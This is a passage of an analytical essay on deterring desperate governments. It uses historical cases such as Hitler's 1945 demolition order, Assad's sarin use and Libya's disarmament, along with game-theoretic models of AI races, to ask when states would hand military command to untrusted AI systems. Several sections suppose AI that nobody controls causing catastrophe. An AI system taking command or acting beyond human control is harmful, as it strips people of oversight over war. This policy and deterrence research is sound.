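On 19 March 1945 Hitler ordered the army and the Nazi party's regional governors to wreck every factory, bridge, railway and power supply in Germany that the enemy might use. According to Albert Speer, his armaments minister, Hitler had told him that if the war was lost the nation would be lost too, so there was no need to preserve what it would live on. The order fits well with the argument that punishment fails to deter people with nothing left to lose, because Hitler had stopped valuing anything that would outlast him.

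Speer toured the front persuading generals, governors and factory owners to delay or ignore the order, and by the end of the month he had talked Hitler into letting him decide how to carry it out. He gave this account while on trial for his life, and historians have treated it with suspicion. The army still blew up many bridges, but much of German industry survived. Mayors, managers and workers also protected it, and they did not need a foreign threat to do so because they expected to live in Germany after the war and would need its power stations.

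### Syria

By 2013 Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, had lost large parts of his country to rebels, including suburbs of Damascus. He had a large stock of chemical weapons. In August 2012 President Barack Obama said that moving or using a lot of them would cross a "red line", as quoted by the American Foreign Policy Council. On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in the Damascus suburbs. The American government suggested in its assessment that Assad's forces were frustrated at failing to clear the rebels out of the capital.

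Assad was losing ground when he used chemical weapons despite Obama's threat, but disbelief in that threat explains the attack at least as well as desperation does. He was not close to ruin in the way Hitler was, since he still held most of Damascus and had the support of Russia and Iran. He also had good reason to doubt Obama, who had done little about smaller chemical attacks that spring.

What followed also suggests that Assad still had something to lose. Obama threatened a military strike in early September, according to The New York Review of Books, and John Kerry, his secretary of state, promised that it would be "unbelievably small". Even so, the United States and Russia then agreed on a deal that removed most of Syria's chemical weapons, according to Responsible Statecraft (2023). A ruler expecting ruin would have had no reason to give up his best weapons to avoid a small strike.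 Assad expected to stay in power, and he did.

Assad also kept some sarin or made more. International investigators blamed his forces for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, which the United States answered by firing cruise missiles at an airbase. They also blamed his forces for a chlorine attack on Douma a year later, when he was winning the war and his army had almost finished retaking the Damascus suburbs. His government seems to have used gas when it was useful and the likely punishment was tolerable, as one would expect of a secure ruler facing a weak threat. When rebels overran the country in late 2024 and he faced certain defeat, there were no reports of chemical attacks. It is unclear whether he had usable weapons left, but he was able to flee to Moscow.

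### Wars in larger numbers

In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (2006), Alexander Downes studied wars between states from 1816 to 2003 and recorded which governments had deliberately attacked civilians, for example by bombing cities or using a blockade to starve people. Governments were more likely to do this in a war of attrition, in which neither side could win quickly and casualties kept rising, or when they intended to annex the territory where the civilians lived. Democracies were no more restrained than other states.

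Downes attributes attacks on civilians in wars of attrition to desperation. His finding supports the idea that governments break more rules as their prospects get worse, but it is limited evidence about how they respond to threats. The desperate governments he studied wanted to win and to save their own soldiers' lives, and many were not facing ruin. Britain, for example, did not expect a German occupation when it blockaded Germany in the First World War. In many of these wars, there was also no definite threat to punish attacks on civilians.

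Written rules did not work noticeably better. In *Covenants without the Sword* (2006), Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco studied wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that governments that had signed treaties protecting civilians deliberately killed fewer civilians than governments that had not.

Schneider cites a RAND count of 76 conflicts between 1816 and 1974, in 17 of which a weaker state started a war against a stronger one. He thinks some of those governments attacked because they expected their chances to be even worse later, while others overestimated themselves or cared more about a cause than about surviving. The count leaves out weak states that considered a war and decided against it, so it does not measure the rate at which deterrence fails.

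### How much so few cases can prove

| Case | Had the means? | Expected ruin? | Faced a threat? | What the leader did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq 1991, chemical weapons | Yes | No | Yes, but it may not have reached him | Held them back |
| Iraq 1991, Kuwait's oil wells | Yes | No | Yes, with the same doubt | Burned them |
| Iraq 2003, chemical and biological weapons | No | Not until very late | Yes | Had nothing to use |
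| Germany 1945, nerve agents | Yes, but few ways to deliver them | Yes | Yes | Held them back |
| Germany 1945, demolition | Yes | Yes | No specific threat | Ordered it, but others obstructed it |
| Syria 2013, sarin | Yes | Probably not | Yes, but a doubtful one | Used it |

Only the German nerve agents meet all three conditions, and Hitler didn't use them. So these wars do not prove that threats fail against doomed leaders, but they also include no case of a threat restraining a leader who expected ruin and had a promising way out. When threats do seem to have worked, on Hitler in 1943 and Assad in 2013, the leaders expected to stay in power.

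Historians also find it hard to judge whether a threat worked in any single case. They cannot observe what Saddam would have done in 1991 without Baker's warning. Saddam, Hitler and Assad ruled almost alone, and Schneider cautions against applying lessons from such governments to ones that share power.

Chemical weapons also differ from AI in how much they could help a losing leader, which probably makes these cases look too reassuring. Gas had little chance of saving Hitler in 1945, or of beating American troops who had trained to fight in it. A leader with nothing to lose may still not use a weapon if it won't help him. The leaders in the earlier example turn to an AI system because it might win the war, so they have a much stronger reason to break the rule than Hitler had.

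### People around the leader who still have something to lose

By March 1945, no threat could deter Hitler, but he could not wreck Germany's factories by himself. The people he needed expected to outlive him, and other states can threaten people in that position.

In *Address to the Nation on Iraq*, broadcast two days before the invasion, George W. Bush (2003) gave Saddam Hussein and his sons 48 hours to leave the country. He also told Iraq's soldiers and officials not to destroy oil wells or obey any order to use weapons of mass destruction. He warned that the United States would prosecute war crimes and that following orders would be no defence, but said that units that followed American instructions could avoid being attacked. Bush said it was too late for Saddam to stay in power, but not too late for the army to "act with honor".

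Nobody knows how well this worked. Saddam had no chemical weapons, so his officers never had to refuse an order to fire them. Most of the oil wells survived, but he may never have wanted to burn them.

"Deterring Terrorism" (Trager and Zagorcheva, *International Security*, winter 2005–06) argues that an attack depends on more than the terrorists who are willing to die, whom many experts had concluded could not be deterred. It also depends on less committed people, such as those who provide support. States can threaten these people in the ordinary way, particularly during the long preparation that a major attack requires. A government also depends on people who can be threatened this way, including the colonel who maintains its computers.

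The colonel also weighs his own risks. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that his side will shoot him if he refuses a forbidden order, and a 60 percent chance that the victors will catch and execute him if he obeys and his side loses. If the order can't prevent defeat, refusing is safer. But if the order might win the war, he faces the victors' court only if it fails. At a 50 percent chance of success, his risk from obeying falls to 30 percent, the same as from refusing. Above that, obeying is safer.

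Threatening subordinates with punishment should therefore work better against the use of gas in a lost war than against the use of an AI system that might win one. The threat's effect also depends on how closely the regime watches its own people. A collapsing government might lose the power to punish disobedience, which would make it easier for subordinates to refuse orders. But in Germany, mobile courts-martial were still having soldiers shot for desertion in the last weeks of the war, and many Germans obstructed Hitler's demolition order anyway.

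Leaders can also prepare for disobedience. In the talk that the Washington Institute summarised, the former US Army colonel Kevin Woods said that Saddam picked commanders of the Special Republican Guard, the unit that protected his regime, for nepotism, stupidity and cowardice. Foreigners may find cowards easier to frighten, but so does their own president, who is closer to them. Trager and Zagorcheva write that deterring particular individuals weakens a terrorist group only if it has trouble replacing them. A president who needs only a few officials to carry out a handover to an AI system would have little trouble replacing one who refused.

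In October 1962, Fidel Castro, Cuba's leader, expected an American invasion within days. Schneider recounts that Castro and his brother urged the Soviet government to fire its nuclear missiles in Cuba at the United States, although this would probably have killed them both and destroyed their country. But the Soviet Union controlled the missiles, and its leaders, who had their own country to lose, withdrew them.

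Threatening punishment early is more promising than picking out the right colonel. Before an AI system can take command, somebody has to install it, connect it to the weapons and train the army to rely on it. Much of this work might happen months or years before the war turns, when even the president still has a lot to lose, so other states might deter him by threatening to punish those early steps. But many of the same steps are legal and useful in an army that keeps its officers in charge, so a rule would have to distinguish ordinary equipment from preparation for handing command to AI.

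Trager and Zagorcheva recommend threatening the political goals of the most committed actors instead of their lives. Their example is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a rebel group in the southern Philippines. The Philippine and American governments accommodated some of its political demands and could withdraw those concessions if it helped al-Qaida. This worked as a threat because the group had already received concessions it wanted to keep.

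## Why a threat fails without a credible promise of something better

Every threat of punishment, like the one to the Philippine rebels, must come with an assurance. Schelling's example was the warning "One more step and I shoot", which can stop an intruder only if he believes he won't be shot if he stops. An intruder who expects to be shot either way may make "a desperate grab for the gun", in the words of Defense Priorities (2025), an American foreign-policy think tank.

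Assurance affects the baseline. Take the secure state, whose baseline is 70, and suppose its leaders come to believe there is a 90 percent chance that their enemies will destroy them even if they obey. Obeying is then worth only 7 to them, and they would rather gamble on an AI system with a 10 percent chance of success. Threats alone, without any lost battle, have made them desperate.

The losing government's baseline was 2, and even the harshest punishment for a failed gamble left the gamble worth 10. If its enemy offers peace terms that raise the baseline to 15, the government obeys even without a threat. But its leaders have to believe the offer. If a broken promise means ruin, terms worth 15 deter them only if they think the enemy is at least two-thirds likely to keep its word. Terms worth 30 need only one chance in three, so a generous offer can partly make up for a doubtful promise.

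### Why strong states find it hard to promise restraint

Governments put much more effort into threats than into promises. The political scientist Reid Pauly found that US National Security Strategies published since 1987 contain, on average, about thirteen times as many threats as assurances (*When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to his 2025 book *The Art of Coercion*).

Pauly thinks the neglect has a deeper cause, which he calls the assurance dilemma. He explains in the book's first chapter, *The Assurance Dilemma*, that whatever a state does to make its threat more believable tends to make the matching promise less believable. An army massed on a border shows that the state can carry out its threat, but the same army could attack after the other side has given way. Sending the army home to prove good faith weakens the threat.

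Even a state that means to keep its word may end up breaking it. Its sanctions may punish several kinds of behaviour at once, so a government that gives way on one of them gets no relief. An ally or a hostile legislature may decide to punish the government anyway. A government that confesses to a secret programme may reveal things that make the other side angrier. Sometimes a state loses control of its forces. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of Pauly's book, describes how a German commander threatened in 1940 to bomb Rotterdam unless it surrendered. The city surrendered, but his order to call off the raid reached the air base too late, and the bombers came.

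Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro tested part of this in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021) with a survey of 1,028 Americans. Respondents read about an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China threatened to act against American forces in the East China Sea if the United States refused. The researchers randomly varied whether the scenario gave China or the United States the stronger forces in the region, and whether China had kept a 2020 deal with Vietnam over other islands or had since pressed Vietnam for more.

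On five-point scales, Chinese military superiority made the threat about 0.4 points more credible to respondents and the promise about 0.2 points less credible. A record of keeping the deal with Vietnam made the promise about 0.35 points more credible and respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist, but did not change the threat's credibility. Superiority also made respondents more willing to give way, since it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the promise. Cebul and colleagues suggest that superiority could weaken the promise more than it strengthens the threat for a state whose threats everyone already believes.

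These effects are small. China's record explained only about 2 percent of the variation in how much respondents trusted its promise. The respondents were ordinary citizens imagining a dispute over islands, and nobody in the scenario faced ruin. The experiment is better evidence that people notice promises at all than of how a government facing ruin would weigh one.

The finding about China's record also suggests a way out of the dilemma, because a state with a history of restraint can make a believable promise without weakening its threat. Before the book, Pauly argued in his doctoral thesis, *Stop or I'll shoot, comply and I won't* (2019), that the credibility of threats and the credibility of promises do not always move in opposite directions. But a state earns such a record over years, so it cannot produce one in the middle of a war.

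### South Africa, Libya and Iran

Pauly tests his theory on governments that other states pressed to give up nuclear weapons programmes. From 1975 the United States and others pushed South Africa to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states promise not to build nuclear weapons. He writes in *I at Least Want to Be Guilty* that its government backed down from one planned nuclear test in 1977 but otherwise refused and built six bombs.

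South Africa was also under pressure to end apartheid, its system of racial rule. Government documents show that its leaders expected economic sanctions to continue whatever they did about the bomb. Ronald Reagan's administration tried to separate the two issues in the mid-1980s, until Congress passed comprehensive sanctions over apartheid. South Africa began dismantling its bombs in 1989, as apartheid was ending, and Pauly attributes this to its leaders' wish to keep the bombs from a Black-majority government. The case helps explain why the pressure failed, but it cannot show that a better promise would have worked.

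Libya is a stronger test, because the threats grew for years while its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, held out. American aircraft bombed one of his homes in 1986, and he continued his nuclear programme. Pauly argues in his chapter on Libya, *They Will Laugh at Us*, that the threats failed because the demand was too large, since the United States wanted Gaddafi gone and no promise could make that acceptable to him.

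In 1998 the United States and Britain separated their demands on Libya. The United Nations would lift its sanctions if Libya handed over two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, while American sanctions would stay until Libya gave up its weapons programmes. Libya handed over the suspects in April 1999 but kept the programmes. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush sent word through Algeria's president that Gaddafi must give up his weapons or lose everything. Gaddafi then paid A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani who sold nuclear technology on the black market, at least $100 million for a plant to enrich uranium.

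Secret talks on Libya's weapons began in March 2003. Gaddafi suspected a trap, and told his foreign minister that if he admitted to the programme, the Americans would use the admission against him as they had used accusations against Saddam Hussein. The Americans and British hid the talks from Israel and from John Bolton, a hard-line American official, either of whom might have wrecked the talks. In October they seized centrifuge parts on a ship bound for Libya. Bolton wanted to announce the seizure publicly, but the negotiators showed their evidence to the Libyans in private. Gaddafi's son later said that this discretion had reassured his father.

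On 13 December 2003 American troops captured Saddam Hussein. Gaddafi then tried to postpone announcing that Libya would give up its weapons programmes, and he asked for fresh assurances. If fear alone had moved him, the capture should have made him hurry. Britain's prime minister, Tony Blair, spoke to him by telephone for half an hour, and Libya made the announcement on 19 December.

Bush's government credited the invasion of Iraq for Gaddafi's concession. Pauly accepts that the invasion made Gaddafi more willing to risk conceding, and the hesitation after Saddam's capture fits Pauly's account better than Bush's. But that hesitation lasted only a few days, and much of the story comes from negotiators and Gaddafi's son, who all had reasons to remember the bargain as one made in good faith. The private evidence was also a threat, because it showed Gaddafi what his opponents could publish.

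Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions. This bargain is the main example in Pauly's *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024). Barack Obama's administration kept Iran's missiles and foreign policy out of the talks, and Iran's negotiators insisted on knowing which sanctions were tied to which issue. New legislation limited how far Congress could interfere with the relief. Inspectors already knew a good deal about Iran's past weapons work, so Iran had less to fear from admitting it. According to Pauly, Iran negotiated only after the danger of an Israeli attack had receded, which is hard to explain if threats persuaded it.

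Other accounts point to the election of new presidents in both countries and to the benefits Iran received, and Pauly's evidence does not exclude either. Iran's decision to cut back its weapons work in 2003, after the invasion of Iraq, also counts against his theory, because nobody had offered it any assurance. Pauly replies that this concession was only partial, and that a government will accept a shakier promise to escape a worse punishment. His reply is plausible and fits the arithmetic, but it means the theory can explain a concession whether or not a promise came with it.

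All three governments could expect to survive for some time if they refused. Japan in 1941 was closer to the losing government in the example. The United States had supplied about 80 percent of Japan's oil and then cut it off. Japanese diplomats offered concessions in August and September, and President Franklin Roosevelt responded with new conditions. In November, when Japan was ready to concede more, he added ten further demands. Japan's leaders knew how strong the United States was, but by Pauly's account they concluded that the embargo would never end whatever they did, and they attacked. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared their decision to a desperate operation on a man with a terminal disease. But the United States also wanted Japan out of China, so Japan's leaders may have been unwilling to meet its terms as well as doubtful that doing so would end the embargo.

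### What Gaddafi's fall did to later promises

In June 2006 Britain and Libya signed a letter in which each promised not to use force against the other. In 2011 Libyans rose up against Gaddafi, and American and British aircraft joined a bombing campaign that helped the rebels overthrow him. The rebels killed him that October.

Pauly found from memoirs and press interviews that Obama and his advisers hardly discussed the 2003 bargain when they decided to intervene in Libya. Obama recalled only that a few younger staff members worried that countries like Iran might decide they needed nuclear weapons. The senior officials were trying to prevent a massacre. So a promise can fail without anyone planning to break it, because the people who made it have left office and their successors are thinking about something else.

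North Korea has cited Libya as a reason not to disarm. In May 2018 Bolton, by then the national security adviser, proposed the "Libya model" for North Korean disarmament. State media replied that the Americans had persuaded Libya to disarm and then "swallowed it up by force". North Korea had already tested six nuclear devices and may have wanted an excuse to keep them, so Libya may not have been its real reason.

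Iran made its nuclear deal four years after Gaddafi's death, which suggests that a broken promise to one government does not ruin every later promise. Pauly wondered whether reputation matters less than Washington thinks, according to a profile in a Harvard newsletter (Edel-Hänni, 2018). But a government that has lost by trusting a promise asks for more the next time. The United States left the Iranian agreement in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. By 2021 Iran wanted guarantees, and it wanted to verify that sanctions relief had reached it in practice (European Leadership Network, 2021).

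### Giving a losing government something to keep

An enemy can raise a losing government's baseline most directly by limiting its own war aims. It might promise to retake lost territory and go no further, as the coalition in effect did with Iraq in 1991. Such a promise can be hard to believe, because victory tempts the winner to want more. In October 1950, American forces that had been defending South Korea crossed into the North. Mao Zedong, China's leader, then stopped believing American promises of restraint and sent his army into the war, according to a study by Thomas Christensen that Cebul and colleagues cite. Stopping at a visible line is more convincing than a statement, because the other side can see whether the army stays there.

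Promising limited aims might also encourage aggression by making defeat less harmful. If a state's baseline is worth 70, victory 100 and defeat 2, it would start a war only if it thought its chance of winning was above about 69 percent. If defeat were worth 15, that threshold would fall to about 65 percent. The promise would therefore tempt a few more governments into war, but none would want to lose, because 15 is still far worse than 70.

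A leader's prospects may be much worse than his country's, and exile can improve them. Cebul and colleagues note that fear of prosecution can lead autocrats and their generals to cling to power, and a safe home abroad would remove that fear. But hosts can change their minds, as Nigeria did when it took in Liberia's president, Charles Taylor, in 2003 and gave him up for trial three years later. A host that has its own quarrel with the victors is safer, as Russia has been for Bashar al-Assad.

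Offering exile gives leaders little reason to make threats, because few secure leaders would provoke a war to live abroad. Its main drawback is that the leader's victims get no trial. Pauly cites Andrew Miller's finding that armed groups attack civilians less after the International Criminal Court indicts people linked to them, but that the attacks return to their old level if the court does not lift the indictments. If that holds for presidents, a court that cannot drop a case has less influence over them than one that can. The offer of exile would also have to cover the officials who could carry out a handover to an AI system, because they may fear the victors as much as the president does.

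In a guarantee, another state promises protection. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States pledged not to invade Cuba. Pauly argues that this pledge mattered more to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, than the secret American promise to withdraw missiles from Turkey. Historians found in Soviet archives that Khrushchev was preparing to accept the pledge alone, although most accounts give the missile withdrawal more weight.

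Written commitments can fail. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil after the Cold War and received security assurances, but Russia invaded it in 2014 and 2022. A guarantee is more convincing when the guarantor has soldiers in the country, but few states will risk their soldiers for a regime that started the war. A regime protected this way might also feel free to provoke its neighbours again.

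States that lead in AI could also offer a share of its benefits, such as income, medicines or computing power. Models of AI races contain a similar remedy, in which the winner shares the prize. A share is worthless to leaders who expect to die within months unless another promise keeps them alive to enjoy it, so the offer would do more good before a war than at the end of one. It also works only if the leading states keep providing the share. Between 2009 and 2019 the US Treasury added twice as many names to its sanctions lists as it removed, which suggests that governments find it easier to impose burdens than to deliver relief.

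Paying is also the most likely of these offers to reward threats. In 2016 Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, threatened to send Syrian refugees on to Europe, and the European Union gave his country billions of euros in aid. As Pauly points out, though, the money went to housing the refugees in Turkey, which left Erdoğan with less to threaten Europe with. Payments to a government tempted by AI could likewise fund things that make a handover less attractive, such as more staff officers and better communications. States could also offer the same share in advance to every government that obeys the rule, so that a government would get nothing extra by making threats.

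### When a promise can replace denial of capability

Gaddafi gave up his weapons programmes and had less to bargain with afterwards. A losing government that keeps its AI system under human command would still have the system to bargain with. Its enemy would have a reason to honour the peace terms, because breaking them might provoke the government into handing control to the AI, which the terms were meant to prevent. But other countries would remain exposed to that danger, and taking the system away would also remove the enemy's reason to keep its word.

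Promises work best when the system is unlikely to succeed. At a 10 percent chance of success, the enemy has to offer terms worth a little over 10, which it might do by sparing the leaders' lives. At a 50 percent chance, the terms have to be worth more than 50, which is closer to a favourable peace than to mercy, and an enemy that is winning has little reason to agree. A smaller offer would still make punishment more effective. With a baseline of 15 and a 50 percent chance of success, other states would need a 70 percent chance of ruining a government that won by breaking the rule, down from 96 percent with a baseline of 2.

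No promise will help if the enemy is set on destroying the regime, as the Allies were in 1945. Sometimes an ultimatum only looks like an offer. After September 2001, Bush told the Taliban to hand over Osama bin Laden or share his fate, and later explained that their defiance would strengthen the case for an attack. Making a promise credible also takes time. Libya's final bargain took nine months of secret meetings, even though the governments were not at war. A collapsing government may have only weeks, and it would have to trust an enemy that is still shelling its cities. Other states don't need its trust if they can prevent it from getting the AI system.

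## When losing the AI race is itself seen as ruin

A state can believe it has nothing left to lose even when nobody is attacking it. Suppose its leaders think a rival will soon build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) and will then be able to end their country's independence. They would see obeying a rule against untrusted AI as waiting for that to happen.

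Leaders who believe that losing the AI race means ruin expect less from holding back, just as they would if they distrusted an enemy's promise, so even a secure state may want to gamble on an untrusted system. But the ruin they fear depends on a decision the rival has not yet made, unlike that of a government whose army has collapsed. If the rival fears them in the same way, each state's preparations give the other more reason to race.

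### Why a worse catastrophe may not slow the race

Fear of the AI itself might still hold both states back, since a system that nobody can control could ruin the country that built it along with everyone else. The finance scholar David Tan argues that this fear makes no difference to a race already under way. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper he revised in May 2026, models two states competing to be the first to deploy a powerful AI. The leader pays an investment I. With probability π the AI is safe and has a value V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise the AI is unsafe, and a catastrophe costs each state D. The expected payoffs are

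Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from the catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it cancels out when the state compares the two. Waiting gives a state no protection, because the rival's AI would be just as dangerous to it as its own.

Leading beats following once the AI's value passes what can be called the race threshold:

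V = I / (π(1 − 2S))

Tan also works out a survival threshold, the value above which the leader expects to gain from deploying:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / (π(1 − S))

Suppose the investment is 10, the AI has a 50 percent chance of being safe, and there is no prize for second place. The race threshold is then 20, however bad the catastrophe would be. The survival threshold is 120 if each state would lose 100 in the catastrophe, and 1,020 if each would lose 1,000.

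If the AI is worth 60 and the catastrophe is 100, the leader expects 30 − 50 − 10 = −30 and the follower expects −50. Deploying brings an expected loss, but coming second brings a larger one, so a state that expects its rival to deploy will try to deploy first. With a catastrophe of 1,000, the leader expects −480 and the follower −500. Both states are far worse off, but leading is still better by 20.

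Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". Its width is the survival threshold minus the race threshold. Here that equals the loss from the catastrophe, so the width grows from 100 to 1,000 as the loss does. Tan's formula subtracts in the opposite order, which reverses the sign, but he is right that the region widens. Safer AI narrows it. With a 90 percent chance of safety and a catastrophic loss of 1,000, the race threshold is about 11 and the survival threshold about 122.

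Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a first strike survives, so waiting is worth about 0 to it. A failed strike brings retaliation it could have avoided, so the loss from retaliation doesn't cancel out of the comparison. Suppose a first strike has a 50 percent chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal, and mounting it means a loss of 10 whether or not it succeeds. Winning must then be worth 120 to justify the strike if retaliation would mean a loss of 100, and 1,020 if it would mean a loss of 1,000. More destructive weapons therefore make an attack less attractive.

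But waiting is safe in the nuclear case only if the other side also waits. Schelling worried in 1960 that two nuclear states might each attack because it feared the other was about to. A government that expects a nuclear attack whatever it does faces ruin from waiting too, so the harm from war no longer affects its calculation, much as the catastrophe no longer affects Tan's.

Fear of a catastrophe can even speed up the race if each side trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. Suppose a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, and a state thinks its own AI has a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 45 percent chance. By Tan's formula, the race threshold falls from 20 to 10. If the state puts the rival's chance at 40 percent, the threshold falls to 0, so it would deploy a worthless AI to keep the rival from deploying a more dangerous one. Tan finds this reasoning in statements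 by the heads of several AI companies. He also expects that a serious but survivable accident would not slow the race, and might accelerate it.

### What changes if the rival might hold back

The race threshold comes from comparing leading with following, which leaves out the case where neither state deploys and both get 0. For an AI worth 60, that is better than leading at −30, so a state that could count on its rival to wait would wait too. A state would gain by deploying against a rival that was holding back only if the AI's value were above the survival threshold. So in the range where Tan's states race towards an expected loss, mutual restraint would be stable if they trusted each other.

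Two rival states would not need to trust each other completely to hold back. Suppose each has an even chance of being first if both deploy. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, waiting is better when the rival is at least 25 percent likely to wait. If it counts as a loss of 1,000, 2 percent is enough. The size of the catastrophe matters once the rival might hold back, because waiting then offers some chance of avoiding it.

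Tan writes that the losing state would no longer be sovereign, but in his equations a state that comes second to a safe AI gets 0, the same as if nobody had deployed. In *Nuclear fallacy*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, he went further and wrote that states regard guaranteed defeat as worse than a high risk of catastrophe. Representing that belief requires a penalty for coming second, which the table adds for an AI worth 60 with a 50 percent chance of being safe.

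| Cost of a catastrophe | Cost of second place if the AI is safe | Deploy while the rival waits | Wait while the rival deploys | How likely the rival must be to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | −30 | −50 | 25% |
| 100 | 100 | −30 | −100 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 0 | −480 | −500 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | −480 | −1,000 | 35% |

If a state considers losing the AI race as bad as an AI catastrophe, it expects ruin if it waits while its rival deploys, whether or not the AI is safe. To hold back, it therefore needs much more confidence than it otherwise would that its rival will also wait, though still far less than certainty.

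A study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, gives restraint a place in the game from the start. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, have two countries choose between steady and accelerated development. The first to succeed gets A and the second gets B. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c for the added risk. With both on the same path, each has an even chance of being first, but if only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. Neither country then gains by breaking a mutual restraint as long as

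c > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

Suppose first place is worth 100 and second place 20, and a country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent. Accelerating gains it 0.3 × (100 − 20) = 24, so restraint is stable if the added risk lowers its expected payoff by more than 24. If second place meant subjugation, worth −100, the gain would be 60, and the risk would have to lower its payoff by more than that.

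In Abraham and colleagues' model, mutual acceleration is also stable, however great the risk. Once the rival has accelerated, both countries bear the risk anyway, so joining in only improves a country's chance of coming first. The risk therefore cancels out of the country's choice, as it does in Tan's model. The two studies mainly differ in what they assume about the rival. Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, whereas in his model the rival is already accelerating.

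In a longer version of the RAND model, the countries choose in each round whether to accelerate until one succeeds, and they earn returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. Restraint can last because each side threatens to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates. The threat becomes weaker as the finish gets closer because fewer rounds remain to carry it out.

In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) examine how bad a catastrophe has to be for states to pause, assuming that racing carries a 15 percent risk of one. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas imply that each will pause if the other does once the catastrophe costs about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. If the other state races, the catastrophe has to cost about 9 times that value.

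Roussel and colleagues assign defeat a value of 0 and catastrophe a value below that. A government that considered defeat and catastrophe equally bad would keep racing against an equal rival even if the rival paused. A state that has fallen behind is also harder to restrain. Suppose the leader would win nine times out of ten when both sides follow the same policy. If catastrophe is between about 1 and 3.7 times as bad as victory is good, the leader pauses and the laggard races, an outcome they call Subversion.

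Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a compatible result for companies, which they think might extend to the United States and China. In their model, the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits rises as the leading firm's AI gets further ahead of safety research. If that risk is high enough, racing forever is not an equilibrium, because each firm has profits to lose and can reduce the danger by slowing down, provided its rival does not overtake it. The firm that is behind still races until it catches up, but this adds no risk in the model, where risk depends only on the leader's position. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress.

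There is little evidence from human behaviour, as opposed to mathematical models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1 but raised that player's chance of a setback. Increasing the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference to how often people chose the unsafe option. Players took more risks after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, though this result came from an exploratory analysis and was statistically weak. Because the risk fell only on the player who took it, the experiment does not test Tan's cancellation, but it does suggest that competitors pay more attention to each other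 than to the size of the danger.

It isn't clear that the United States and China are in the kind of race Tan assumes. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence first. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slowing the development of frontier AI, and several of his competitors voiced support. But the same month, as Rendall and colleagues note, President Donald Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

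### Whether second place would really be ruin

Trump's slogan bluntly restates a claim that has circulated in Washington for some time. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, from a 2024 essay series, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage". That year a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AI that matches human abilities in every area.

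*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs the argument for racing in order to dispute it. In this argument, AI that can do most human work would speed up research and economic growth, and a country with a large enough lead in both could turn that lead into military superiority. If AI also speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months might grow too fast for anyone to close. Some analysts worry that the winner could find its rival's missile submarines or build an impenetrable missile defence, which would cancel the rival's nuclear deterrent.

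Each step is open to doubt. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could thwart such attempts and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others expect spies to wipe out any lead. New designs also have to be procured and produced before they can change a war, which gives the loser of the race time to catch up.

The fear that losing the AI race means ruin is weakest for the states most able to race. A nuclear power would lose its independence only if the winner could find or stop almost all of its missiles before the loser could copy the winner's system or hide its weapons better. States without nuclear weapons have more reason to worry, but few of them could build superintelligence themselves.

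The belief that losing the race means ruin is also an argument against racing. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, a race to build it could provoke a war between great powers and raise the risk that nobody controls the result. They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it could trust the other to do the same.

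The belief that losing the AI race means ruin affects a government's baseline just as much when it is mistaken, but outsiders can't easily tell who sincerely holds it. Companies gain from talk of a race. OpenAI, for example, has argued that certain rules, including some on copyrighted material, would hurt American prospects against China. Governments that want money for AI have a similar reason to sound alarmed.

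### Who would collect, and who would share

Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. One is to make the leader alone liable. The leader would have to put money in escrow or a catastrophe bond before deploying, and would forfeit it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Because the follower pays nothing, this cost does not cancel out.

Tan calculates that the liability must be twice the loss each state would suffer in the catastrophe. If that loss is 100, a liability of 200 raises the race threshold from 20 to 220, the value at which deployment would be worthwhile for the two states together. He concedes that nobody could post that much for a global catastrophe, and thinks the rule would work best for smaller disasters.

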